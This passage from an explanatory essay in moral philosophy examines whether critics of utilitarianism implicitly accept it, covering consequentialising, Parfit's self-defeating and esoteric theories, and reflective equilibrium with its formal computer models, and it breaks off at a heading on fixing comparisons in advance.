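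Anna's own ranking now implies that she should refrain, as the rule requires. Her killing is worse "for her" than two killings by Boris in the sense that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill, not that she would suffer more. Philosophers who defend such rankings usually say that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, an idea they share with Williams.

But which outcome is better now depends on whose ranking is used. If a bystander could lock a door and keep Anna away from her victim, he should leave it open according to his ranking, but Anna should hope, according to hers, that he locks it. Utilitarians traditionally thought morality gives everyone a common goal, which the restated rule does not do.

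The ranking may also have to change over time. Suppose that yesterday Anna set a trap that will kill two people tomorrow, and she can disarm it only by killing someone today. All the killings would be hers, so killing today is worth −30 and leaving the trap is worth −60. By this ranking she should kill. Some philosophers think this would still be wrong. To match their view, a killing that Anna commits now must count for more than one that results from her earlier actions. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), S. Andrew Schroeder describes a project that allows value to be "agent- and time-relative".

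Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that consequentialists do not have to give up agent-neutral value to accept rules like Anna's. He distinguishes outcomes partly by how they appear to the agent, so "I kill one person" and "Anna kills one person" can describe different outcomes even when Anna is the one choosing. What varies from person to person is then part of the outcomes.

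### Theories that resist the recipe

If every moral theory could be consequentialised, consequentialism would be empty. Saying that an act is right if it produces the best outcome would only mean that it is right if it is right. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that consequentialism is not empty, because some theories cannot be consequentialised. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if no available alternative would lead to a higher-ranked world. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions.

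The theory must give different people the same answer when they choose between the same worlds. Anna's rule fails this condition. If Anna and Boris could each choose between a world where only Anna kills and one where only Boris kills, the rule would require each to choose the world where the other kills.

It must also never imply that all of a person's options are wrong. If a theory has an absolute rule against breaking promises, a man who has promised to be in two places at once acts wrongly whatever he does. No ranking can match that verdict, because one of his options always ranks at least as high as the others.

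The third condition is that if one outcome is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second must be wrong whenever the first is available, whatever the other options are. Brown's example of a theory that fails this condition permits any act that produces at least 80% of the highest total well-being available.

| Totals available | Lowest total permitted | Permitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
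| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100, 120 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

In the first choice, 100 is permitted and 80 is wrong, so 100 would have to rank above 80. But then 80 should also be wrong in the second choice, where 100 is still available.

Brown concludes that a ranking like Anna's couldn't meet his definition even if value is relative to the person choosing. Suppose we add 1,000 to both figures in Boris's row. His outcomes now score far above Anna's, but nobody's duties change, because nobody has to choose between an outcome in Anna's ranking and one in Boris's. Many rankings therefore fit the rule equally well, and the rule doesn't identify any one of them as the good. Portmore and others could drop the requirement that there be exactly one ranking, so the disagreement here is partly about what "consequentialism" should mean. But even if they did, Anna and Boris would still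 have different goals.

### An empty victory

Even where the recipe works, other theorists can use a similar one. Suppose a Kantian thinks an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she could "Kantianize" utilitarianism by adding that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises happiness. The resulting theory agrees with utilitarianism about every act. If restating Anna's rule proves that its defenders were consequentialists all along, then by the same reasoning utilitarians were Kantians. *Going Algorithmic* treats such restatements as possible evidence that our verdicts about cases don't determine which moral theory is correct.

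James Dreier, who helped to develop the recipe, doesn't claim that it settles the dispute in consequentialism's favor. He thinks that a theory and its consequentialist restatement may differ only in notation, like the same temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If so, neither the critic nor the consequentialist concedes anything by accepting the restatement.

Portmore goes further than this, because he thinks that consequentialism contains a compelling idea worth keeping, and that an agent's reasons for preferring one outcome to another explain why an act is right. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross had already argued the reverse. In their view, we think of broken promises as bad only because it is wrong to break a promise.

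Christopher Howard (2021) raises a similar objection with the case of a mafia that will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that killing the sixth person is wrong because of that person's value. On his view, a consequentialist would have to appeal instead to your preference not to do the killing yourself, which seems self-indulgent. Portmore replies that the sixth person's value can explain why you ought to have that preference, and that the preference then explains why the killing is wrong.

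This reply is coherent, but accepting it means accepting most of the critic's point, because respect for a person, rather than total well-being, now explains the ranking. Defending a consequentialist theory that forbids the surgeon to operate in Transplant doesn't defend utilitarianism, which requires the operation.

### What "the best outcome" means

Premise 2 is attractive because preferring a worse outcome to a better one seems perverse. Foot would answer that "better" here only describes what a benevolent person should want, so the premise treats the aim of one virtue as the goal of all morality.

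Dreier objects that it can be fitting to prefer a worse outcome. A father may prefer his own children's safety to that of a neighbour's children, even if the neighbour's children are in greater danger. The example suggests that "best" could mean either best from everyone's point of view or best from the agent's. On the first reading, premise 2 is distinctively consequentialist, but anyone who thinks that Anna mustn't kill has already rejected it. On the second, the best outcome is the one the agent ought to prefer, which makes the premise more plausible, but the critic can accept it too. Benjamin Sachs points out that once a consequentialist works out a ranking to match common morality, other theorists can adopt the same ranking. They can then agree that people may always produce the outcome they ought to prefer.

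Brown suggests that a critic can reply more bluntly by denying that there is any such thing as "the good", meaning a single thing that everyone ought to maximise. The critic then need not make the odd claim that we should sometimes fail to maximise the good.

Both replies help with Transplant, where the critic objects to what the surgeon does. They fit the Repugnant Conclusion less well, because nobody acts in that case and the critic only says that one population is better than another. She can't call the larger population a worse outcome while maintaining that "worse outcome" has no clear meaning. She could follow Foot and ask which population a benevolent person should want, but many utilitarians will answer that it is the larger one.

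### Judging utilitarianism by its results

Some critics object that the world would be a terrible place if people followed utilitarianism. This invites a second version of the charge:

1. The critic says that following utilitarianism would have terrible results, such as frightened patients and cold friendships.
2. These results are terrible because they make people's lives worse.
3. So the critic judges utilitarianism by its effect on well-being, which is the utilitarian standard.

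The conclusion is too strong, because a person can judge something by a standard she doesn't share. Someone who shows that a weight-loss diet makes people heavier doesn't have to think that weight matters. Similarly, the critic could be trying to show that utilitarianism fails by its own standard.

Parfit argued that this attempt fails. He imagined "pure do-gooders", people who always try to make outcomes as good as possible. Most of our happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They might also deceive themselves about results.

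This could make a population of do-gooders worse off. Suppose that becoming a do-gooder lowers a person's happiness by 30 units. If few others are helping, her efforts give other people 200 units. If everybody joins in, the easy opportunities run out and each person's efforts give others only 20.

one do-gooder: 200 − 30 = +170

everyone a do-gooder: 20 − 30 = −10 per person

Utilitarianism then implies that a few people, but not everyone, should become do-gooders. It doesn't fail on its own terms, because it doesn't recommend the motives that would have the bad effects. Parfit called this indirect self-defeat. He contrasted it with direct self-defeat, in which people cause the bad effects by doing exactly what a theory requires. Direct self-defeat might refute a theory. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes his view that there is nothing necessarily wrong with the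 indirect kind.

The defence has an awkward consequence, which Parfit called blameless wrongdoing. In his example, Clare helps her own child out of love when she could give a much greater benefit to a stranger. On the utilitarian view she acts wrongly, yet it would also be wrong for her to stop loving her child, because parents' love does so much good overall.

Parfit argued that a theory isn't absurd just because it implies that people should make themselves do wrong. His example doesn't depend on utilitarianism. A criminal will kill your children unless you let him film you in some obscene act. You know he will later use the film to blackmail you into helping with minor crimes, and that you will give in to save your career. You should let him make the film, even though your later crimes will be wrong. Most critics of consequentialism would agree.

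### Theories that people should hide

It might even be better if people didn't believe utilitarianism at all. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. To show that this doesn't make a theory false, he imagines that Satan knows the best moral theory, whatever it is, and makes belief in it have bad effects by that theory's own standard. If the theory condemns deception and coercion, for example, Satan makes everyone who believes it more deceitful and coercive. We would then have reason to avoid believing the theory, but Satan's interference would not be evidence against it.

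Parfit doubted that consequentialism is wholly self-effacing. If everyone forgot it and adopted a different morality, nobody would think to revise that morality when circumstances changed, even if it began to make nuclear war more likely. At most, he thought, a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep evidence of why the others had stopped.

That would make the theory esoteric, meaning known only to a few. Sidgwick accepted this possibility and added that the doctrine recommending secrecy should itself be kept secret. Williams mocked this as "Government House" utilitarianism, because it treats most people like the natives of a colony.

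The critic has an objection here that doesn't rely on the utilitarian standard. Rawls held that a moral theory must satisfy a publicity condition, meaning that everyone should be able to accept it and openly acknowledge it to one another. The condition is plausible if people construct morality together, or if, as Scanlon thought, morality concerns what we can justify to each other. But if moral truths are independent of us, it is hard to see why we should be able to accept and openly acknowledge all of them. Parfit left the question open because he thought settling it would take at least another book.

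The second version of the charge therefore applies only to critics who object that utilitarianism would reduce well-being. It doesn't apply to the critic who relies on Transplant, because she objects even though well-being increases in that case. It also doesn't apply to the critic who says that following utilitarianism would be bad for fairness, since well-being isn't her standard.

### Letting well-being in at all

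The remaining version is the most serious for critics who think that well-being is one component of what matters:

1. The critic grants that well-being matters in itself, as it does when the hermit has a toothache.
2. Well-being adds up across people, and there is no limit to how much of it there could be.
3. The other values at stake have only finite weight.
4. So a large enough gain in well-being outweighs all of them, and the critic agrees with utilitarians about the most extreme cases.

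Cowen's theorem supports this reasoning if the critic ranks all outcomes on a single numerical scale and doesn't let extra utility become almost worthless. Anna's rule also gives way once Boris would kill enough people. If her own killing counts as −30 and each of his as −10, she should refrain if he would kill two people (−20) but kill if he would kill four (−40). Even if her own killing counted a thousand times as much as one of his, she should kill if he would kill 1,001.

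This is a problem for the proxy argument in particular, because the critic was supposed to agree with utilitarians in ordinary cases and disagree in extreme ones. But someone who gives a finite weight to the rule against killing disagrees with them most clearly when the numbers are modest, as in Transplant, and agrees with their verdict when the numbers are enormous. She still rejects utilitarianism, but she can't cite an enormous gain in well-being as a case where well-being has stopped mattering.

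She could reject premise 3 and give the rule infinite weight. Parfit mentions a view of this kind from Cardinal Newman, who held that all mankind suffering "extremest agony" would be less bad than one venial sin. Few people can accept that. Infinite weight also causes trouble when people are uncertain. Driving to work carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and any chance of an infinitely bad result, however small, outweighs every finite benefit of going to work. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses consequentialising more practically, restating his own non-consequentialist theory as a ranking so that he can apply the mathematics of decision-making when an agent lacks full information.

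A critic can instead reject premise 2. Contractualists, for example, can grant that everybody's well-being matters without granting that the sum of well-being matters. This is the most direct answer to the charge, and it fits the suspicion that only the total is a proxy. But as the lifeboat case showed, it is then difficult to explain why the crew should save five people instead of one.

Only a critic who thinks well-being is purely a proxy can reject premise 1, and the hermit's toothache makes that position hard to defend.

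### What survives each version of the proxy claim

The proxy claim has stronger and weaker forms, which are compatible with different parts of utilitarianism. In the first column of the table, well-being matters only because of other goods, and outcomes alone still decide what is right. In the second, well-being is one good among several rather than a proxy, and many arguments from extreme cases establish no more than this. In the third, each person's well-being matters, but the total is a proxy for equal concern. In the last, some deeper values call for respect and limit what people may do to promote well-being. "Possible" means that a critic could accept the utilitarian claim but doesn't have to.

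| Utilitarian claim | Well-being is a proxy for other goods | Well-being is one good among several | Only the total is a proxy | Some values call for respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone decide whether an act is right | Yes | Yes | Possible | No |
| Only well-being makes an outcome good | No | No | Possible | Possible |
| Well-being adds up | Only as an indicator | Possible | No | Possible |
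| Everyone counts equally | Possible | Possible | Yes, but not as equal weight for equal benefits | Possible |
| The agent must choose the best option | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |

When utilitarians say that a critic has accepted the core of their theory, they usually mean consequentialism, the claim in the first row. Critics in the first two columns have accepted that claim, those in the third may have, and those in the last have not. But the critics in the first two columns have also rejected the claim that only well-being makes outcomes good, and a theory without that claim is not utilitarian.

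## How reflective equilibrium would decide

Utilitarians and their critics can agree about which claims an extreme case challenges and still disagree about whether to give those claims up. Most moral philosophers would try to settle this by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting our judgements and principles to fit each other. In 1955, Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference in a similar way, by checking them against the inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by checking them against the rules. Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice*, and Norman Daniels developed it into a way of choosing between moral theories.

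### The method step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* and Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describe the method in slightly different ways, but both include these steps:

1. Collect considered judgements. These are moral judgements that a person makes when she is informed and calm and has no stake in the answer. They can be about a single case, such as Transplant, or as general as the judgement that everyone's suffering matters.
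2. Propose principles that would account for these judgements.
3. Look for conflicts between the principles and the judgements.
4. Revise one or the other. In Knight's example, someone who thinks that lying is always wrong, but also that it wouldn't be wrong to lie to save a life, can give up either belief.
5. Bring in background theories, for example about psychology, society or the nature of persons.

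The person repeats these steps, because each revision can create new conflicts, and treats the result as provisional. Knight applies the conditions in the first step to himself, reporting that he was writing at 9.32 in the morning after a good night's sleep.

A background theory can support a moral principle without appealing to any moral case. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, give the example of personal identity. Rawls took persons to be fundamentally separate. Parfit thought the boundaries between them matter much less than we suppose. If he is right, a trade-off between two people is more like a trade-off between two stages of one life. Someone who finds Parfit's arguments convincing has a reason to accept utilitarian trade-offs, whatever she thinks of Transplant.

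To prevent circular reasoning, Daniels added the condition that a background theory must have some support besides the judgements the moral principle is meant to explain. Suppose someone believes in the separateness of persons only because she thinks the surgeon mustn't operate. She can't treat that separateness as a further reason against the operation, because she would be counting one judgement twice. The condition applies to utilitarians too. If utilitarianism is someone's only reason for thinking that the distance between killer and victim is irrelevant, she can't use this belief to discredit the objection to pushing a stranger off a footbridge.

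Rawls allowed people to discard hesitant judgements, but Knight objects in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that ten hesitant judgements may together deserve more weight than one firm judgement. The disagreement matters for the Repugnant Conclusion, because a person may be much less sure of her judgement about a population of a hundred trillion than of her judgement about a surgeon and six patients. On Rawls's view she can ignore her reaction to the larger population, which leaves utilitarianism with one fewer counterexample, while on Knight's view her reaction still counts, though she will probably be readier to give it up.

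### Narrow and wide, conservative and radical

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit the judgements she started with, and corrects only small irregularities. In a wide one, she considers every principle she might plausibly accept, the arguments for and against each, and the relevant background theories. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task, and in his own book he compared his principles with only a few rivals.

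The philosopher Michael DePaul drew a different distinction, which Knight adopts. In the conservative version of the method, a person revises her judgements only to remove inconsistencies, giving up those she held least firmly at the start. Perhaps a machine could do this for her. In the radical version, reflection or experiences unrelated to philosophy may lead her to reject even her firmest judgements. Knight's example of such an experience is a white middle-class man watching a film about the daily lives of black working-class women.

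Utilitarianism is unlikely to survive a narrow and conservative equilibrium, because most people start out sure that the surgeon must not kill his patient. But that result would mostly describe what they already believed. The result of a radical equilibrium is harder to predict. Someone might spend a month on a ward with people waiting for transplants and realise that she had been picturing only the patient who would be killed, and not the five who would be saved. Or she might come away more certain that no surgeon may treat a person as a supply of organs.

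### The surgeon's case

Suppose a woman starts with these considered judgements:

- The surgeon in Transplant must not kill his patient, even if he is certain of success and secrecy.
- A lifeboat crew that can reach only one of two rocks should save the five people on one rock rather than the single person on the other.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one.
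- A stranger's pain is as bad as her own.

Utilitarianism accounts for all of these judgements except the one about the surgeon. Under a rival theory, people should do as much good as they can but never kill someone as a means to an end. This theory accounts for all four judgements, but it needs an extra principle.

Utilitarians have four standard responses to a conflict of this kind. One is to accommodate the judgement by arguing that it doesn't conflict with their theory. Utilitarians also want surgeons who would never consider the operation, so if the woman's judgement is about real surgeons, she can keep both the judgement and the theory. This response applies when she looks for conflicts between her judgements and the theory. It fails if she still condemns the operation after thinking carefully about the case exactly as described.

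Another response is to debunk the judgement, as Singer tried to do by tracing our horror of violence at close range to our evolutionary past. This uses psychology as a background theory. If the argument succeeds, the woman should remove the judgement from her list or give it less weight. But the argument seems to have limited force here, because Foot's doctor needs no violence to obtain the organs.

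Utilitarians can also show that rival theories fare no better. If the woman's rule against killing still holds when one death could save a million people, it seems monstrous. If it doesn't, she has to say how many lives are enough, and any number she picks will look arbitrary. This response doesn't make the utilitarian verdict on the surgeon any more plausible, but when she compares principles, it may persuade her that she will have to give something up whichever theory she chooses.

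Finally, utilitarians can bite the bullet by accepting that the surgeon should operate and revising their judgement to fit the theory. Reflective equilibrium allows this because any judgement can be revised. Doing so has a drawback, though, and they use the other responses largely to reduce it.

In Transplant, utilitarianism still conflicts with a judgement that is hard to give up. Few lives are at stake, most people still condemn the operation when they think about it calmly, and the rival theory fits the woman's other judgements as well as utilitarianism does. Most people who start with her judgements will probably reject utilitarianism.

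### The Repugnant Conclusion

Utilitarians are in a better position to reject the judgement that ten billion excellent lives are better than an enormous number of lives barely worth living.

Utilitarians will find it hard to accommodate the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. That judgement is about which world is better, not about what anyone should do, so distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure doesn't help. At most, a utilitarian can suggest that people are picturing lives of misery and would object less if they pictured lives that really were worth living. But debunking the judgement is more promising here than in Transplant, because people respond poorly to very large numbers and nobody has experience of populations that size.

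Comparing utilitarianism with its rivals helps utilitarians most in the case of the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a step in Huemer's argument about three worlds, although each step looks like an improvement. If she ranks populations by their average well-being instead, she must prefer a million tormented people to one person whose torment is slightly worse. If she follows Nebel, she must accept that some populations can't be ranked. Since every option requires her to give up something plausible, she gives up less by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion than by accepting the utilitarian verdict in Transplant.

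A person could therefore accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still condemn the surgeon. She would think that more total well-being makes an outcome better, but that some acts are wrong even when they bring about a better outcome. On her view, utilitarianism is false, but total well-being is not a proxy for anything. So a critic who relies on several extreme cases can't assume that our judgments about them will all survive reflection, or that the cases all support the same conclusion.

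### Why the result depends on weights

Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should respect people's economic choices, and that nobody should suffer poverty when there is enough for everyone. She compares a utilitarian principle with one modelled on Rawls's. The utilitarian principle conflicts with her beliefs about hard work and economic choices, because going against those beliefs might sometimes increase total well-being.

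But Oona also believes that determinism is true and that it rules out moral responsibility. If nobody is responsible for working hard, perhaps nobody deserves a reward for it. She could drop both moral beliefs and have a coherent utilitarian view. She chooses the other principle because she trusts her moral beliefs more than her views on free will. If she had been less confident in her moral beliefs, she might well have become a utilitarian.

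Some invented numbers show how much can depend on such priorities. Suppose utilitarianism fits 8 of a person's 10 judgements and has a simplicity of 1, while a rival fits all 10 and has a simplicity of 0.5. She gives fit a weight of w and simplicity the remaining 1 − w:

utilitarianism = 0.8w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − 0.2w

rival = 1 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.5w

Utilitarianism has the higher score when w is less than 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure the simplicity of a moral theory, but it lets us see what happens when the two sides argue about the judgements. The table changes one assumption at a time.

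| Change to the example | Utilitarianism wins if the weight on fit is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 71% |
| Debunking removes one of the two judgements that utilitarianism doesn't fit | 82% |
| The rival turns out not to fit one of the ten judgements | 83% |
| The two judgements that utilitarianism doesn't fit count three times as much as the others | 54% |
| The person adds ten easy judgements that both theories fit | 83% |

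The last row shows a flaw in this way of keeping score. Easy judgements, like the one about the promised lunch, don't favour either theory, yet adding ten of them raises utilitarianism's score to 18 out of 20. A critic could lower it by describing a dozen variants of Transplant and counting each one. A fair score would require a rule for deciding which judgements count as different, and there is no agreed rule.

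### Whether a good theory can survive a counterexample

Brian Weatherson argued in *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003) that a theory's simplicity can justify keeping it despite a clear counterexample. He was discussing the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a man glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief is true and justified, but most people would say that he doesn't know what time it is. After Edmund Gettier published cases of this type in 1963, most philosophers concluded that the theory was false.

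Weatherson replied that intuitions are often wrong. He thought that respecting any of the faulty ones would mean replacing a simple, systematic and largely successful theory with a complicated and untidy one. Perhaps philosophers should have kept the theory and tried to explain why such cases mislead us.

A utilitarian can say the same about Transplant. On Weatherson's view, a theory's other successes help show whether an apparent counterexample is genuine. Similarly, an astronomer whose reading contradicts a well-tested theory will check the telescope first.

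How much this helps utilitarianism depends on its other successes and on how complicated its rivals are. Many of its successes are in ordinary cases, where its rivals do just as well. Adding a rule against killing is a modest complication compared with some definitions of knowledge that philosophers proposed after Gettier. And utilitarianism is less simple than it looks if well-being consists of several goods that someone has to weigh against each other. Some philosophers also deny that simplicity should count for much in ethics. Ross, for instance, thought that fitting the facts matters more for a moral theory than being simple.

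### Reflective equilibrium on a computer

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. A person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which consists of one or more principles. The model scores her whole view as follows:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

"Account" measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments. "Systematicity" is higher when a few principles have many implications. "Faithfulness" measures how many of her original commitments she has kept. The weights a, s and f add up to 1.

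She chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that her score never falls and that the process always ends. They use simple networks of sentences without background theories, so they model a narrow equilibrium.

One of their examples has two rival principles, P and Q, and five judgements, A to E. P implies A, B and C but rules out D. Q implies C, D and E but rules out B. Someone who starts by accepting all five judgements can end up with either P or Q. The two end points score equally well, and a random choice along the way determines which one she reaches. If she starts by rejecting D and accepting the other four, she ends up with P.

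Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applied the model to a very small version of the trolley debate. A person begins with three judgements: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The network also includes the principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. With the weights Freivogel chose, she adopts this principle and concludes that the bystander may not divert the trolley. A utilitarian would keep the judgement about the bystander and give up the other two. The network contained no utilitarian principle, so the example doesn't show which theory would do better in a fair comparison.

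Freivogel tested whether people with different starting points would come to agree by generating 13,000 random networks and giving each one two random sets of initial commitments. About half of the 26,000 runs reached a full equilibrium, in which no other view scores higher and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Of those runs, 77% had only one such end point. But when both starting points in a network each led to a single end point, the two end points were the same in only 27% of cases.

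Even so, the process made people's views more compatible. The two initial sets of commitments were consistent with each other in only 7% of pairs, but the final sets were consistent in 31%. Freivogel also tried every possible starting point in each of thirty networks. In a typical network, 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but there were only 22 different end points, so the method excludes many views. Yet in every network, each sentence was part of at least one end point and its negation was part of another. If moral judgements behave like these random sentences, a person could use the method correctly and end up on either side of the dispute about the surgeon.

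*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model and reports even less agreement. Each of ten simulated people has a rule that covers a central case and others sufficiently like it, and they consider new cases one at a time. When someone's rule conflicts with her intuition about a case, she can change the central case, change how similar other cases must be, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision. When the ten people began with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even people who began with the same rule tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions.

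This suggests that a few more trolley cases may not settle the matter, because each conflict between a rule and an intuition gives people another chance to respond differently. But the simulated people never talk to one another and never reconsider a case they have accepted or rejected. Philosophers do both, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who shared information would agree sooner.

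*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compared the original model with three variants. According to its summary, rather few end points were full equilibria, and a model's performance was often highly sensitive to the weights. The networks had at most 18 sentences, but a reconstruction of a single paper on the trolley problem needs 25. With 25 sentences, a person would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments each time she revised her own.

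None of this research establishes what the weights should be. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the weights might be part of the method, vary with the topic, or depend on each person's choice. If people may choose, a utilitarian who gives more weight to simplicity and a critic who gives more weight to fit can both use the method correctly and never agree.

### Objections to the method

Singer complained in 2005 that the wide version of the method is "close to vacuous". It seems to exclude nothing if it allows a person to reject all her ordinary moral judgements and rely on a self-evident axiom, as some utilitarians would like to do. Scanlon answers, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that this is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds, because reflective equilibrium does exclude deciding in advance that some class of judgements needs no further support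 or doesn't count.

These restrictions affect both sides. Singer had suggested in 1974 that it might be best to forget our judgements about particular cases and start from something close to self-evident axioms. Under Scanlon's version of the method, a utilitarian can't start that way, though she can try to discredit those judgements one by one. Nor can a critic treat her own verdict on Transplant as beyond revision. But Scanlon's answer confirms that the method can't settle the dispute by itself, because it requires people to consider every relevant argument and the outcome depends on those arguments.

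A more serious objection is that the starting points may be unreliable. Richard Brandt asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone whose considered judgements include a duty to occasionally kill people at random. Knight replies that a wide search would probably eliminate such a judgement, and that science can't always correct bad starting points either. Someone who thinks he has a religious duty to ignore all evidence about the origin of fruit flies could follow the best scientific procedures and remain a creationist.

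Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede more to the critics. They doubt that agreement among beliefs can justify them unless some of the beliefs are credible to begin with. If some are, fitting them together can make them more credible still. So if our judgements about a hundred trillion people have no credibility of their own, we can't give them any by making them consistent with each other. Their support would have to come from more reliable judgements, through principles we have reason to trust at that scale.

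Kauppinen and Hirvelä also argue that a person can know something about morality without a coherent moral view. She might know that bombing harmless civilians is wrong even though she accepts a misguided theory. If so, a critic could know that the surgeon must not operate without being able to say why. This weakens the utilitarian response that rival theories fare no better, because the lack of a good rival theory doesn't show that the critic is wrong about the case.

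The remaining worry is that the method can lead to several stable end points, as Rawls acknowledged. Scanlon advises finding where two people first disagreed and asking who made the better decision. Suppose a utilitarian and a critic agreed about everything until the utilitarian gave up her judgement about Transplant for a simpler theory. They can then argue about whether simplicity was a good reason to give it up. If they conclude that both decisions were reasonable, Scanlon would say that two conflicting views can be equally justified. Knight adds that a justified view can still be false.

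### What would make one value deeper than another

The claim that one value is deeper than another is about explanation as well as priority. Reflective equilibrium is well suited to questions of priority, because a person can consider cases where two values conflict and see which one she is willing to sacrifice. Questions of explanation are harder to answer this way. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, a theory accounts for any judgement it implies, but they acknowledge that explaining a judgement may take more than implying it.

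A rule-consequentialist and a contractualist could accept the same rules and so fit the same judgements equally well. The rule-consequentialist would think the rules matter because of their good consequences, and the contractualist because nobody could reasonably reject them. Daniels hoped that background theories would help us distinguish principles that explain our judgements from those that merely fit them. Here the relevant background theory would be about what morality is for, and philosophers disagree about that at least as much as about Transplant.

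They also disagree about what sort of fact they are looking for. Moral realists think that moral facts hold independently of what anyone believes. If they are right, equal concern is deeper than total well-being only if it is the reason total well-being matters, whether or not anyone discovers this. Reflective equilibrium can at best discover such a fact, and may miss it. When a random choice determines whether someone ends up with P or Q, at least one of those end points must be mistaken, because P and Q contradict each other. A realist who gives weight to simplicity also has to explain why the simpler moral theory is more likely to be true.

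Constructivists think that moral facts depend on the result of some procedure of reasoning, or on which judgements belong to a coherent set. If reflective equilibrium is that procedure, it creates the fact about which value is deeper. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give two reasons why this view is unpopular. The wrongness of torture doesn't seem to depend on our beliefs about it, and different moral truths might hold for people with different coherent sets of beliefs. A constructivist faced with P and Q would have to say that neither is correct, or that each is correct for the people who reach it. Rawls's own view is more complicated. He proposed that principles of justice are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and used reflective equilibrium to test whether this was a fair way to choose.

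For a subjectivist, what is right depends on a person's own attitudes, so the deeper value is the one that explains her other concerns and she would put first after reflection. Whether reflection finds this value or creates it depends on how much her attitudes had already settled. Almost everyone already cares about the hermit's toothache, and reflection only makes that concern explicit. But if Alexander is right that familiar examples never determined what we value in very strange conditions, there may have been no fact about whether she cared more about equal concern or total well-being in a world of a hundred trillion people. If so, she could choose either without making a mistake, because she would be creating her deeper value rather than discovering it.

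Critics who conclude that utility was only ever a proxy imply that some other value was deeper all along. A realist can claim this, and so can a subjectivist whose attitudes were already settled. But a subjectivist who made up her mind while thinking about the Repugnant Conclusion can say only that she now treats utility as a proxy.

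## How to use a theory trusted only within a range

People often have to act before settling which of their values are deeper. Suppose a health official funds the treatments that add the most well-being for the money, and thinks this is the right way to choose between hip replacements and asthma inhalers. But she would never let a surgeon kill one patient to save five, and she doesn't believe that any number of lives of muzak and potatoes could be better than ten billion excellent ones. She trusts utilitarian reasoning only within a range, so she needs to know where that range ends and what to do beyond it.

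The title of McLaughlin's *The train to crazy town* compares utilitarian reasoning to a train that reaches a more absurd conclusion at each stop. McLaughlin doubts that the official can get off wherever she likes, because the later conclusions follow from the same premises as the earlier ones. To reject a later conclusion, the official would have to give up a premise she accepted at the start.

### A theory for the middle range

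In the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), Cowen suggested that utilitarianism is only a "mid-scale theory". He thinks it works well for policy questions, such as whether to have rent control or tariffs, but badly for smaller questions, such as how to live one's own life, and for much larger ones, such as whether humans should destroy wild nature if most animals' lives are bad.

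Cowen's reason is that people can never fully leave behind their partial standpoint when they reason about morality. His guest, William MacAskill, is a philosopher and a leader of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. MacAskill thought it a toss-up whether a civilisation founded by humans would be better than one founded by aliens. Cowen said he would still bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans in a war. Cowen would probably win, but that would only show that people are partial, not that they ought to be.

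MacAskill found Cowen's limit ad hoc. Nearly everyone accepts counting lives when the choice is between saving one and saving ten, so he asked at what number it stops working: "Is it a thousand lives? A million lives?" He preferred to look for the fault in expected value theory, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast benefit differs in kind from counting lives. Cowen answered that the Repugnant Conclusion involves no probabilities.

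The official could also limit the theory by subject instead of size. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (John Q, 2023) treats utilitarianism as a political philosophy about how to distribute a community's resources, rather than a system of individual ethics. On this view, utilitarianism doesn't apply to the chemist George's decision about whether to take the weapons job. But the limit doesn't exclude a government policy of holding a lottery among healthy citizens and using each loser's organs to save five patients. To exclude this policy, the official has to say that people's organs aren't part of the community's resources, which she can't derive from utilitarianism.

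### Fixing the comparisons in advance

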